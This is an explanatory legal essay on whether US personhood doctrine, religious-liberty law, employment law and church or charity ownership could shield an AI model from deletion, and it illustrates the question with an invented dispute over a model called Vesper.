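# Could churches, trusts and nonprofits give AI systems legal protection?

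## What it would mean for the law to protect an AI system

Legal protection for an AI system means any rule or court order that stops someone from deleting the system, altering it or switching it off. No legislature has passed a statute for that purpose. AI companies regularly retire old models and generally need nobody's permission to erase them. Some people want to change this because they suspect the systems can suffer, or because they are attached to a particular one or revere it. Without a statute, they have turned to older legal forms that let something other than a living human own property or appear in court. These include churches, charities and trusts, and the legal personality that Indian courts have recognised in Hindu deities and that New Zealand's parliament has given to a river. Religious-liberty law might also help protect an AI system through the rights of its human followers.

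Hoel and Aguirre (2026), who oppose AI personhood, report in *The Rights Monster* that at least four US states already prohibit it. But personhood is only one route to protection, and an AI system would not need to be a person under several of these older forms.

### Legal persons and juristic persons

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties of its own. Human beings are natural persons, and all other legal persons, such as companies, cities and universities, are juristic persons. Chesterman (2026) observes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that nearly all juristic persons are groups of people acting together, but he lists temples in India and the ecosystem of Ecuador among the exceptions. He thinks most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and none should for now.

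The idea developed in the medieval church. A monastery needed to own land for longer than any monk lived, and lawyers traditionally credit Pope Innocent IV's commentary of 1250 with the solution, the *persona ficta*. As Hoel and Aguirre point out, Innocent thought that a monastery had no soul, so its rights differed in kind from a human being's. *Ficta* comes from a verb that meant "made" rather than "unreal", according to Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* Guilds used the same device, as did seventeenth-century joint-stock companies, whose investors wanted continuity and a limit on their risk. In the *Dartmouth College* case of 1819, the US Supreme Court described a corporation as an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". Congress later wrote a general definition of "person" into federal law.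 It now covers corporations, companies, associations, firms, partnerships, societies and joint stock companies as well as individuals, but it does not list software.

Different legal persons have very different rights. A company can own land and sue, but it cannot vote or marry. An infant can inherit a house but cannot sell it. Many theorists therefore treat personhood as a bundle of separable rights and duties, which lawmakers can combine differently for different entities. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) applies this idea to AI and describes personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations", where "addressable" means that other people can identify the AI system and hold it to account.

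Legal personhood can impose obligations on an AI system without protecting it from being shut down. A legislature could require the system to pay for the damage it does but give it no right to continue running. Companies are legal persons, and shareholders can still vote to dissolve a healthy one.

Alexander and colleagues describe a less flexible picture, in which most legal systems sort everything into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. They cite a New York judge who wrote in 2015 that there is no "in-between" position. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a court must decide yes or no whether a claimant counts as a person for that claim, but what a person may then do is still open.

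### Holding a right, having an owner, being the object of a right

People arguing about "AI rights" often confuse three positions an AI system could be in. It might hold a right itself, so that other people owe it a duty. It might belong to an organization that has rights, as a pipe organ belongs to a church. Or it might be the object of someone else's right. For example, a customer whose contract guarantees access to a model until 2030 has a right concerning the model, but the model itself has no right.

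The legal philosopher Visa Kurki distinguishes duties that people owe *to* a thing from duties that merely concern it. Kurki (2019), *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, illustrates this with an imaginary Robot Welfare Act. After a society comes to believe that household robots feel pain, its legislature forbids gratuitous cruelty to them. Kurki argues that if the robots matter for their own sake, they now hold rights. They are not legal persons, any more than animals are under cruelty laws, because people still own them. They would probably become persons if nobody could own them and they gained wide protections, so that trying to shut one down counted as attempted homicide.

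Legal protection short of personhood could still be worth having. A statute could forbid the deletion of certain models while leaving them as property. No such statute exists, but the possibility shows that whether a model is a person and whether its owner may delete it are separate questions.

Ownership by a friendly body gives a weaker kind of protection. A church or foundation that owns an AI system can keep outsiders away from it, but can also decide to stop protecting it, unless its founding documents or some other duty prevents that. In Kurki's example, a foundation that exists to preserve an old manuscript can hold rights, though the manuscript itself has none. This is close to what supporters of an AI system might want. Kurki then supposes that an AI system runs the foundation. The AI can hold rights as administrator, on behalf of the purpose set by humans. But if the foundation's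 rules replace the AI every five years, the old one loses those rights when it is replaced, and running the foundation would not by itself save it from deletion.

A thing can be named in the title of a lawsuit without having legal rights. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the wine was nominally the defendant, though nobody thought it had legal claims of its own. Alexander and colleagues explain that courts use such suits to settle who may possess a thing when its owner is absent or unknown.

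### Model, weights, instance and shutdown

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, which the developer holds. To use the model, someone loads the weights onto suitable computers and runs them. Each running copy is an instance. A popular model has a single name but may have thousands of instances running at once, each working on something different, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can start more.

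"Shutdown" can therefore mean several things, with very different results.

| Act | What stops | What remains | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a service | Public access to the model | The weights, and perhaps private instances | Yes, if the developer chooses |
| Halting a running instance | One process and its unsaved working state | The weights and all other instances | In part: a new instance can start from the same weights |
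| Deleting the weights | Any new use of that copy | Copies held elsewhere, if there are any | Only from another copy |

Alteration is a further case. A developer who retrains a model changes its weights, and the earlier version is gone unless someone kept it.

These differences affect what a court could order. If the law protects the weights, a company could comply by locking a storage drive in a vault and never running the model again. That might satisfy a historian, but it would do little for a person who talks to the model every day, and someone who thinks the model is conscious might doubt that an unused file is being kept alive in any sense that matters. If each instance holds the right instead, closing a conversation might violate it. Alexander and colleagues say the literature has not resolved which systems or "system-instances" would qualify. Hoel and Aguirre count the swarm-like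 nature of current systems as a reason against personhood. Copies also make protection harder to enforce, because an order against one company does not bind a stranger who has the same file.

### AI systems as property

In the United States, an AI system is property by default. Alexander and colleagues found that AI systems are legal objects wherever the law has ruled on their status. An owner may usually destroy its property, subject to its contracts and to specific duties such as preserving evidence for a trial.

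The best-known attempt to get an American court to treat an AI system as more than a tool concerned copyright. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing his program, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself as the picture's owner. The Copyright Office refused. A federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the federal appeals court in Washington did the same in March 2025. Judge Millett (2025), in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, reasoned from the text of the Copyright Act of 1976. Under the Act, an author can own property, has a lifespan that is used to set the term of copyright, may leave a widow or children, and can sign a transfer. The Act treats machines as tools wherever it mentions them, and presumes they have an "owner".

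Millett wrote that no single attribute was essential to authorship, since married women in the nineteenth century were authors even when the law barred them from owning their copyrights. She did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, and she left questions about more capable future machines to Congress and the Copyright Office. Her statement that "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything" will be awkward for anyone who later sues on behalf of an AI system, but she was interpreting one statute, about authorship, and nobody had asked the court whether a machine could have an interest in its own survival. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The ruling therefore stands, though the refusal sets no precedent.

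In a 2021 study that looked beyond copyright, the legal scholar Nadia Banteka examined what has persuaded American judges that an artificial entity is a legal person. She searched decisions from 1809 onward for terms such as "legal person" and "juridical entities", left out cases about fetuses and abortion, and narrowed the results to 53. Ten came from the Supreme Court, 22 from lower federal courts and 21 from state courts. She then coded the reasons in each opinion, identifying 32 in all.

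The most common reason courts gave, in 47% of the cases, was that a statute made the entity a person. In 40% they cited the entity's right to sue and be sued, and in 15% they inferred that a statute covered the entity without naming it. Judges hardly mentioned autonomy, intelligence or awareness, which scholars who write about AI personhood tend to discuss. Autonomy came up in one of the 53 cases (2%). Some courts also relied on the fact that the entity was made up of human beings, which is not true of an AI system.

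Banteka concludes that the cases do not support legal personhood for AI systems, that they prevent courts from conferring it, and that legislators should hesitate too. The first claim is well supported, but the second seems too strong. A count of the reasons judges gave in cases about other kinds of entity cannot show that a court would be unable to accept a new reason. Banteka also finds the reasoning in these cases inconsistent and often circular, since courts call an entity a person because it can sue, when the ability to sue is supposed to follow from personhood. Judging by the counts, advocates for an AI system would probably achieve little in court with evidence that it is intelligent, and might achieve more by using a legal form that some statute already recognises.

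### An invented case

Suppose a company, Northgate, announces that it will delete Vesper, a model it has offered to the public for three years. It plans to end the service, halt every instance and erase the weights. Three parties go to court to prevent this. Each needs standing, the right to bring a particular claim. In federal court, a plaintiff must normally show a concrete injury of its own that the defendant has caused or is about to cause and that a court order could remedy.

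The Fellowship of Vesper has several hundred members, who revere the model and consult it every day. They sue in their own names and say that the deletion would destroy the centre of their religious practice. They are natural persons, so nobody doubts that they can hold rights, and their loss is at least arguably concrete. In their suit Vesper is the object of a right, much like a shrine on someone else's land. Their difficulty is that Northgate is in the landowner's position. Storing Vesper would also not be enough, because it is of little use to them if nobody can consult it.

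The Keeling Foundation, a nonprofit, already has a copy of Vesper's weights. Northgate's founder, now dead, signed a deed giving it the copy, which the foundation says it holds in trust to preserve Vesper. Northgate answers that the weights belonged to the company, that the founder had no power to give them away, and that the foundation must destroy its copy. This is mostly a property dispute, so the foundation can claim an injury of its own. Even if the foundation wins, Northgate may still delete every copy on its own machines.

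Joan Pratt, a retired teacher, does not worship Vesper and owns no part of it. She asks the court to appoint her as its guardian, someone with legal authority to act for a being that cannot act for itself, so that she can sue on its behalf. She would lose nothing if the deletion went ahead, so she must persuade the court that Vesper has an interest of its own which the law recognises. American guardianship statutes cover children and incapacitated adults. Pratt would also have to tell the judge whether she proposes to be guardian of the file or of the thousands of instances running from it. Some of those instances might say, if asked, that they did not want a guardian.

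## Religious-liberty claims made for an AI system

Of the three parties trying to save Vesper, only the Fellowship can appeal to religious liberty. Its members do not have to show that Vesper is conscious or has rights of its own. They argue that the law protects their worship, that their worship needs Vesper, and that the law must therefore stop anyone from taking Vesper away. For this to succeed, five things have to be true:

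1. Their reverence for Vesper is a religion in the legal sense.
2. Whoever brings the claim is a "person" under religious-liberty law.
3. The government is causing the harm.
4. The harm is a substantial burden on religious practice.
5. The government has no compelling reason for the burden, or could reach its goal with less interference.

The two most important sources of law for these claims are the Free Exercise Clause of the First Amendment, which forbids government to prohibit the free exercise of religion, and the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 (RFRA), which gives stronger protection but only against the federal government. The usual obstacle for people who revere an AI system is that a company, not the government, decides to delete it.

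### When reverence counts as religion

American courts define religion broadly enough to cover some people who do not believe in God. The leading test comes from *United States v. Seeger* (1965), a military draft case. Congress had exempted men whose objection to war came from "religious training and belief", which it defined as belief in a relation to a Supreme Being. Daniel Seeger doubted God's existence but was devoted to goodness for its own sake. The Supreme Court held that he qualified, because a sincere belief counts if it fills "a place in the life of its possessor parallel to" the place of God in an orthodox believer's life. Five years later, in *Welsh v. United States*, the Court exempted a man who had crossed out the reference to religious training on his form.

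In *Regulating Religious Robots* (2017), the lawyer Ignatius Michael Ingles acknowledges that *Seeger* interpreted a statute, not the Constitution. He adopts the case's test anyway because it could cover beliefs that look nothing like an existing religion.

Judges may not ask whether a religious belief is true. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), prosecutors charged the leaders of the "I AM" movement with mail fraud for claiming they could heal the sick. The Supreme Court held that a jury could decide whether the leaders believed their claims, but not whether the claims were true. An opponent of the Fellowship therefore could not win by calling engineers to testify that Vesper is a file of numbers.

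The opponent could question the members' sincerity. If the members had consulted Vesper every morning for two years and changed how they lived on its advice, a judge would probably believe them. They would have a harder time convincing the judge if they had started calling themselves a religion the week after Northgate announced the deletion, or if a company with a commercial interest in Vesper had paid for the lawsuit.

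Some sincere beliefs also fall outside the definition of religion. The Supreme Court wrote in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) that Thoreau's rejection of the society around him was philosophical and personal, not religious. In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected a RFRA defence from a convicted drug dealer who said he had founded the Church of Marijuana. The court accepted that his belief in the plant might be sincere, but the belief lacked most of the features the court looked for, such as a view of ultimate questions and a comprehensive moral code.

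Bojanovska Popovska (2025), in *If Not a Religion, Then What?*, predicts that governments will resist AI religions in ways they have already used against other groups. She starts with Way of the Future, a church devoted to AI that the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered in the United States in 2017. She identifies three likely responses. Officials could classify an AI religion as parody, as they have the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, or as a sham, an accusation Scientology has faced. They could also restrict it as a threat to public order, under laws on cults and extremism.

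The parody response worked in an American court in 2016, when a federal judge in Nebraska held that the religion of the Flying Spaghetti Monster was satire and ruled against a prisoner who wanted to practise it. But Bojanovska Popovska writes mainly about recognition and registration, which matter most in countries where a religious group needs official approval. Americans can sue without registering a religion, so her argument is probably a better guide to other countries.

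The Fellowship would probably pass this part of the test, but customers who had merely grown fond of Vesper would not. It is less clear whether people who think that deleting Vesper would kill a conscious being would pass. A belief about consciousness is not in itself religious, but Welsh won his case on a moral conviction too, his objection to killing.

### Whose religion it is

RFRA protects "a person's exercise of religion". The Fellowship's members are persons, and the Fellowship itself probably is too. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court allowed a chain of craft shops to leave some contraceptives out of its employees' health insurance because its owners objected on religious grounds. RFRA does not define "person", so the Court used the federal Dictionary Act's general definition, which includes corporations. The majority reasoned that giving a corporation religious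 rights protects the human beings who own and control it. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, called religious exercise "characteristic of natural persons".

Neither opinion helps an AI system that sues in its own name. The Dictionary Act does not list AI systems, and unlike a company, an AI system is not made up of human owners whose beliefs a court could protect by protecting it.

Ingles imagines a military robot in 2045 that refuses to fight because it has become a religious pacifist. Congress responds by requiring the makers of such robots to install a "No Religion Code". Ingles gives two arguments that the Constitution could protect the robot. First, the Free Exercise Clause restricts Congress but does not specify whose religion it protects, so its wording could cover a machine. Second, one purpose of the clause is to let religions grow or decline without government pressure, and a ban on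 Jewish robots would be a government act against Judaism whether or not it directly targeted any human.

The argument from the text works only for the Constitution, because Congress used the word "person" in RFRA. The argument from purpose seems weaker for software than for the rare, individual robots of the story, because a developer could start a million instances that all profess the same creed, and protecting them would hardly leave religions to succeed on their merits.

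Ingles does not think that a robot could win today. He concludes that robots are not "persons" under either law, that making them persons would be a policy choice, and that for now the rights belong to people such as the robot's owner or programmer. An owner who teaches her robot Christianity may be exercising her own religion, as may a programmer who writes code to spread the faith. The programmer could also make a free-speech claim, since a federal appeals court has recognised source code as speech.

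This account does little to help Vesper, because Northgate developed and owns it. The party with the best claim to religious rights over Vesper would, on this account, be the one that wants to delete it. The Fellowship's members would have to base their claim on their own worship instead. American courts have not recognised religious rights held by an object of worship, although Indian courts have had to consider whether a Hindu deity has such rights.

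### When a private company does the harm

Constitutional rights restrain government, not private companies. The First Amendment names Congress, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends its limits to the states. Lawyers call the conduct these rights restrain "state action," which includes the conduct of federal and local officials.

The Supreme Court treats a private body as the government only in narrow circumstances. *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) concerned a nonprofit that New York City had chosen to run public-access television channels under state rules. After the nonprofit suspended two producers who had made a film criticising it, the producers sued under the First Amendment and lost by five votes to four. The Court said a private body may be a state actor if it performs a function that government has traditionally and exclusively performed, if the government compels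 it to act, or if the two act together. Offering a chatbot is not a traditional function of government. Public funding would not be enough either. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Court held that a private school was not a state actor when it dismissed staff, even though nearly all its funds came from the government.

The Supreme Court held in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) that the state is responsible for a private decision if it coerces the decision or encourages it strongly enough. But people who sue over informal pressure have to prove that the pressure caused the decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts. The Court held that they lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for moderating content and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. A developer that deletes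 a model after a call from a federal agency will often have its own reasons as well, such as the cost of running it.

RFRA does not fill the gap, because it provides for "appropriate relief against a government", and defines government to include officials and others who act with the authority of law. In 2006 one federal appeals court let a church use RFRA as a defence to an employee's private age-discrimination suit, because a federal agency could have enforced the same statute. Other appeals courts have since refused to apply RFRA between private parties. Even the 2006 ruling would not help the Fellowship much, since Northgate does not need to invoke any federal statute to delete its own property. State versions often have the same limit. Church Law & Tax's *50-State Survey of Religious Freedom Laws for Churches* says that these laws are less likely to apply in a suit by a private party,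 and that New Mexico's highest court has ruled out such use of that state's law.

Worshippers who object to a federal requirement should therefore sue the government, not the company that obeys it. In *Sutton v. Providence St. Joseph Medical Center* (1999), a private hospital refused to hire an applicant who, for religious reasons, would not provide the Social Security number that federal law required it to collect. A federal appeals court rejected his RFRA claim against the hospital because following the law did not make the hospital a government actor.

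A lawyer might argue that courts are part of the government, so a judge who rules for Northgate takes part in the deletion. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), when it held that state courts could not enforce private agreements to keep Black families out of houses. Later courts have rarely extended that ruling, and Northgate can erase a file it owns without a judge's help.

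### When losing something sacred is a burden

The closest American precedents for a dispute over deleting an AI system that worshippers hold sacred are cases about land. Western Apaches have worshipped for centuries at Oak Flat, in Arizona, and hold ceremonies there that they believe cannot take place anywhere else. The site lies above a large copper deposit and was part of a national forest when the dispute began. In 2014 Congress authorised the government to exchange it for land owned by a mining company, whose mine would leave a crater nearly two miles wide. A nonprofit called Apache Stronghold sued under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act (RFRA). The government won, even though it did not dispute that the Apaches were sincere or that the mine would destroy their place of worship.

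The reasons go back to *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association* (1988). The Forest Service wanted to build a road near places where members of several tribes prayed. The Supreme Court accepted that the road could greatly harm their religion but allowed it, because the government was using its own land and was not coercing anyone to act against their beliefs. The Court relied on *Bowen v. Roy* (1986), in which a father objected to the government's use of a Social Security number for his daughter because he believed it would harm her spirit. The Court ruled in that case that religious freedom does not entitle people to dictate the government's internal procedures.

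In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, held that a burden was substantial under RFRA only if the government made people choose between their religion and a public benefit, or threatened them with civil or criminal penalties. In *Apache Stronghold v. United States* (2024), a majority of the Ninth Circuit rejected this narrow test and accepted that preventing people from practising their religion is also a substantial burden. A different majority, by six votes to five, made an exception for the government's disposal of its own real property, so the Apaches lost.

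The Supreme Court declined to hear *Apache Stronghold v. United States* in May 2025. Justice Gorsuch (2025) dissented, joined by Justice Thomas. Gorsuch argued that RFRA applies to all federal law and contains no exception for government property. Its definition of religious exercise includes the use of real property for religious purposes. He also distinguished *Lyng*, where the road would have left the sacred places standing. According to Gorsuch, no other federal appeals court has adopted the exception. His reading of the text is persuasive, but his dissent has no legal force.

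Another group of plaintiffs tried to reopen the question with *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). In that case, the Supreme Court sided with parents who wanted their children excused from lessons with LGBTQ-themed storybooks. A panel of the Ninth Circuit (2026) rejected the argument in March, holding that *Mahmoud* was about education and coercion and that the 2024 ruling still bound it. The panel acknowledged "grave harms to Native religious practice". The court refused in September to reconsider the panel's decision, with five judges dissenting, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeals Court Declines to Reconsider Oak Flat Land Transfer* (2026). The Center is one of the groups that asked for the rehearing, and its own challenge to the environmental review continues in a lower court.

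These cases suggest that a federal agency could delete its own copy of a revered model. The exception for land would not literally apply, because a file is not real property. But a model on an agency's servers is fairly similar to the Social Security number in *Roy*, which was a record that the government kept and used for its own purposes. The Ethics and Public Policy Center warned in a brief that the Ninth Circuit's approach could put anything vaguely classed as the government's "internal affairs" beyond RFRA.

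The same rulings may help people who revere a privately owned model. If the government orders a company to withdraw the model, it is not disposing of its own property, so the exception does not apply. The general rule then applies, and preventing worship counts as a substantial burden. The Apaches' lawsuit helped establish this rule, although they did not benefit from it. However, Judge Bea objected that the court did not need to overrule its earlier test, since the government won either way, and a later panel might give the new rule less weight for that reason.

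### What the government has to prove

Even a substantial burden may be lawful. What the government has to show depends on whether the Constitution alone applies or RFRA does too.

Under the Constitution, the government often has to show very little to justify a law that burdens religious practice. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), two men had lost their jobs at a drug rehabilitation centre for taking peyote in a Native American Church ceremony, and Oregon denied them unemployment benefits. The Supreme Court held that religion does not excuse anyone from obeying a neutral, generally applicable law. Ingles applies this to an imaginary Michigan law that makes factory robots work seven days a week. A Seventh-day Adventist who builds robots that rest on Saturdays would have to reprogram them, even though this offended his faith, because the law was written to raise productivity and not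 to target religion.

Congress passed RFRA to restore a stricter rule. If a federal action substantially burdens someone's religion, the government must prove that the action serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive means of doing so. In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not impose this test on the states, and many states then passed their own versions. Church Law & Tax counted 27 by April 2024, including a Utah law limited to land use. It found ten states where neither a statute nor a court decision gave comparable protection. One was California, where several leading AI developers are based.

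In a state without such a law, worshippers can still win if the rule they challenge is not really neutral or general. After a Santería church announced plans to open in Hialeah, Florida, the city passed ordinances against animal sacrifice that did not affect butchers. In *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), the Supreme Court struck them down because the city had designed them to stop one religion's practices. A law that let people use a chatbot for business but not for prayer would probably fail too.

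*Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021) could matter more for AI regulation. Philadelphia stopped referring foster children to a Catholic agency that would not certify same-sex couples as foster parents. The city's standard contract prohibited such discrimination but let an official grant exceptions at her discretion. All nine justices sided with the agency, and six joined an opinion holding that a rule with such discretion is not generally applicable, even if the official has never granted an exception. The city therefore needed a compelling reason to refuse the agency an exception. If a state banned a dangerous model but let its regulator grant case-by-case waivers, the model's worshippers could ask for one, and the state would probably need a compelling reason to refuse.

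*Gonzales v. O Centro Espírita Beneficente União do Vegetal* (2006) best shows how RFRA works against the federal government. A religious group with about 130 members in the United States drank a sacramental tea containing DMT, a hallucinogen that federal law bans. Customs inspectors seized a shipment, and the group sued. The government argued that it had to enforce the drug laws uniformly. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument because RFRA requires the government to justify applying the law to the particular people who object. Congress had also already allowed Native American tribes to use peyote, so an exemption for religious use was evidently workable. The trial judge had found the evidence evenly balanced on both the tea's health risks and the chance that it would reach recreational users. Because the government had the burden of proof, that was enough for the group to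 win a preliminary injunction.

So a general appeal to AI safety would not be enough under RFRA. The government would have to explain why it could not let this particular group keep using this particular model. But in *United States v. Lee* (1982), decided before RFRA, the Court refused to excuse an Amish employer from paying Social Security taxes, because the system could not function if people could opt out on religious grounds. Ingles suggests that the survival of humanity might one day be a compelling interest in cases about intelligent machines. Courts would surely accept that, but the government would still have to connect this interest to the model in question.

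### The Fellowship sues twice

In the original case, Northgate announces that it will delete Vesper, and the Fellowship sues. Its members prove that they are sincere and that the deletion would end their religious practice. The judge still dismisses their religious-liberty claims, because Northgate is not the government and no government told it to act. The court does not weigh the members' loss against Northgate's reasons, so the result would be the same even if Northgate were deleting Vesper to save a small amount on storage. The members might have a claim under their contracts with Northgate, as might any other customer.

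In a different version of this example, Northgate wants to keep offering Vesper, but a federal agency, acting under a hypothetical statute, orders it to withdraw the model and delete the weights. The Fellowship sues the agency under RFRA. The members, their beliefs and their loss are the same as before, but now the government is causing the loss.

The agency would probably argue first that the burden is not substantial, because its order is addressed to Northgate and nobody is threatening the members or forbidding them to pray. That argument would have been strong under the Ninth Circuit's 2008 test. It is weaker under the 2024 rule, because the order would make the central practice of the members' religion impossible. Similarly, if an order closed the only winery that makes a church's communion wine, a court would probably see a burden on the church, even though someone else owns the winery.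 No court has decided the question for software, and some judges might well find no substantial burden because the order does not coerce the members.

If the Fellowship gets past this point, the outcome would depend on the agency's reasons. Suppose the agency acted because Vesper had encouraged some vulnerable users to harm themselves. A court could ask why it did not order Northgate to close the public service and keep a restricted one for adult members, with warnings and monitoring. The Fellowship would have a reasonable chance, because deletion seems to go further than the agency needs.

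If Vesper could instead design dangerous pathogens, and Northgate had failed to stop users from getting past its safeguards, the risk would fall on strangers, unlike most of the risk from the sacramental tea. An exemption for several hundred people would leave the weights in existence for someone to steal, and any member could use the same capability. The agency would still have to show that no lesser measure, such as keeping the weights offline, would work. But offline storage would not give the members the daily consultations they are suing for, so the government would probably win.

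If California had issued the order, RFRA would not apply. The Fellowship would have to argue that the state had targeted its religion or had left officials free to make exceptions. Otherwise *Smith* would probably defeat the claim, whatever the state's reasons were.

A victory over the federal agency would also give the members only limited relief. The court could stop the agency from enforcing its order, perhaps only with respect to the Fellowship's access, but it could not use RFRA to make Northgate run Vesper. If Northgate had lost interest by then, it could delete the model. The agency might use this to challenge the members' standing, arguing that a ruling in their favour would not restore Vesper unless Northgate chose to cooperate.

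The best claimant would be a religious developer. If a family of believers owned Northgate and ran Vesper as an act of faith, the order would bind them directly, and they would face penalties for disobeying it. That would be a substantial burden even under the old, narrow test, and *Hobby Lobby* would let them sue through their company. They would also have strong reason to keep the model running if they won.

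### Religious exemptions from using AI

Two American workers obtained religious exemptions in 2026 that let them avoid AI. Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina and a Unitarian Universalist, objected to using AI in her job on religious, ethical and environmental grounds, and her employer agreed in May to excuse her. Jezebel's *Woman Successfully Nabs Religious Exemption from Using AI at Work* (2026) adds that she went back to writing code by hand, and that her denomination had not publicised a position on the matter.

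David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, took inspiration from her. He has been a humanist for about 30 years and believes people should take responsibility for their own decisions, which he thinks generative AI undermines. The university had encouraged staff to use AI but not required it. In August, he applied for an exemption in case AI use became compulsory, with help from a lawyer who works with the American Humanist Association. According to *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the university met Durman and the lawyer to discuss whether his views were sincere. It approved his request on 25 September.

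In both cases the employer made the decision, and no court or government agency ruled on it. Durman applied under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires employers to accommodate a worker's religious practice unless this would cause undue hardship. Mollman (2026) explains in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* that the federal agency that enforces Title VII counts sincere moral and ethical beliefs as well as traditional religion. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a minor cost does not justify refusing an accommodation and that the employer must show "substantial increased costs" to its business.

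The exemptions are some evidence that a nontheistic belief about AI can count as religious, though a judge might not have agreed with either employer. They also show that private companies sometimes have duties concerning religion, in this case because Congress applied Title VII to private employers. Congress has not imposed a similar duty on AI developers towards people who revere their products.

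Title VII would not protect Vesper, because an accommodation only changes what the worker has to do. Mollman notes that the university may still expect Durman to attend meetings that involve AI and work with colleagues who use it, and may review the arrangement as his job changes. The university's AI programme continues, and Durman told Osmonbekov that he was not trying to affect other people's work. A Northgate engineer who revered Vesper could use the same law to ask not to delete it, but Northgate could grant the request and assign the deletion to someone else.

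## Churches and charities as owners of an AI system

The Fellowship of Vesper lost its first lawsuit because Northgate owned the model and was free to erase it. If the Fellowship lawfully held its own copy of the weights, it could keep Vesper running without persuading Northgate or a judge. The members could own a copy jointly as individuals, but their shares would pass to heirs when they died and to creditors if they went bankrupt. An organisation can hold property for much longer. In the United States, a group that doesn't want to make a profit usually forms a nonprofit corporation, which may also qualify as a charity or a church.

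### What a group gains by organising

A nonprofit corporation is a legal person, so it can own a file, rent computers, hire engineers and sue a thief. Setting one up generally takes a short form and a modest fee, and the state doesn't assess whether the project is sensible.

"Charity" and "church" are mainly tax categories. Section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code exempts charities from income tax on most of what they receive and lets donors deduct their gifts. Most charities have to apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for this status and file a public return every year, but churches don't have to do either. Under a 1984 law, the IRS can't open a tax inquiry into a church until a senior official reasonably believes, based on facts recorded in writing, that the church may owe tax or may not qualify for exemption. That law restricts only the IRS, so an AI regulator could still inspect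 the church's servers.

The IRS uses a list of 14 features to decide what counts as a church. They include a recognised creed, ordained ministers, regular services, an established place of worship and Sunday schools. A group doesn't need all of them, but courts give particular weight to whether people gather to worship. In *Foundation of Human Understanding v. United States* (2010), a federal appeals court denied church status to a group that reached its followers mostly by radio and internet, holding that hearing the same broadcast at the same time didn't make them a congregation. The Fellowship would have the same problem if its members consulted Vesper alone at home. A weekly meeting would help. If the Fellowship still failed the test, it could remain a tax-exempt religious charity with ordinary filing duties.

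The government also can't favour churches whose worship looks more familiar. Wisconsin exempted church-controlled nonprofits from its unemployment tax if they were "operated primarily for religious purposes". The state's highest court refused the exemption to a Catholic charity for disabled people because it didn't try to convert its clients or limit its help to Catholics. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Catholic Charities Bureau, Inc. v. Wisconsin Labor and Industry Review Commission* (2025). It reasoned that whether to seek converts is a theological choice, so Wisconsin was preferring some religions to others without the compelling reason it needed. The Court compared the rule to an exemption only for groups that perform baptisms or hold services on Sunday.

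After that ruling, the IRS would have a weak case for rejecting an AI church because it lacked a Sunday school or human clergy. It could still require things that don't depend on doctrine, such as honest accounts. Some of the church's technical work might also fall outside particular exemptions. Justice Jackson argued in a separate opinion that the similar federal exemption from unemployment tax covers only church-affiliated bodies that exist "to perform religious functions" (Howe 2025, *Supreme Court sides with Catholic social ministry over tax exemption*). On her reading, a separate company that ran the Fellowship's servers might not qualify.

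### Could an AI system be a minister?

Church autonomy is the rule that American courts do not decide a religious body's internal questions of faith and leadership. It began with property disputes such as *Watson v. Jones* (1872), in which antislavery and proslavery factions both claimed a Presbyterian church in Louisville. The Supreme Court accepted the decision of the denomination's highest body, which had recognised the antislavery side.

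The most important modern case is about Cheryl Perich, who taught at a small Lutheran school in Michigan. She mostly taught ordinary subjects such as maths and gym, but she also taught religion four days a week and led her pupils in prayer. Her church had given her the title "Minister of Religion, Commissioned". She went on leave with what doctors later diagnosed as narcolepsy, and the school didn't want her back. After she said she would assert her legal rights, the congregation dismissed her. A federal agency sued the church under disability law for retaliating against her. In *Hosanna-Tabor Evangelical Lutheran Church and School v. E.E.O.C.* (2012), Chief Justice Roberts wrote for a unanimous Court that the First Amendment barred the suit, because forcing a church to keep an unwanted minister interferes with its faith. Lawyers call this rule the ministerial exception.

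Roberts declined to give a rigid test for who counts as a minister. He relied partly on Perich's title and on how the church had presented her. Justice Alito (2012), joined by Justice Kagan, wrote separately and gave less weight to titles and ordination than to whether someone leads worship or teaches the faith. The Court moved towards that view in *Our Lady of Guadalupe School v. Morrissey-Berru* (2020), when it said that what matters is what an employee does. Vesper might meet a test based only on function, since it gives the members religious guidance every day. But all these cases were about human employees, and no court has considered whether software could qualify.

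Being recognized as a minister would help Vesper little, because the ministerial exception protects churches from claims about their ministers. Perich lost her case because she was a minister. If Vesper were one too, the Fellowship could replace it with a newer model, and a court would have even less reason to interfere.

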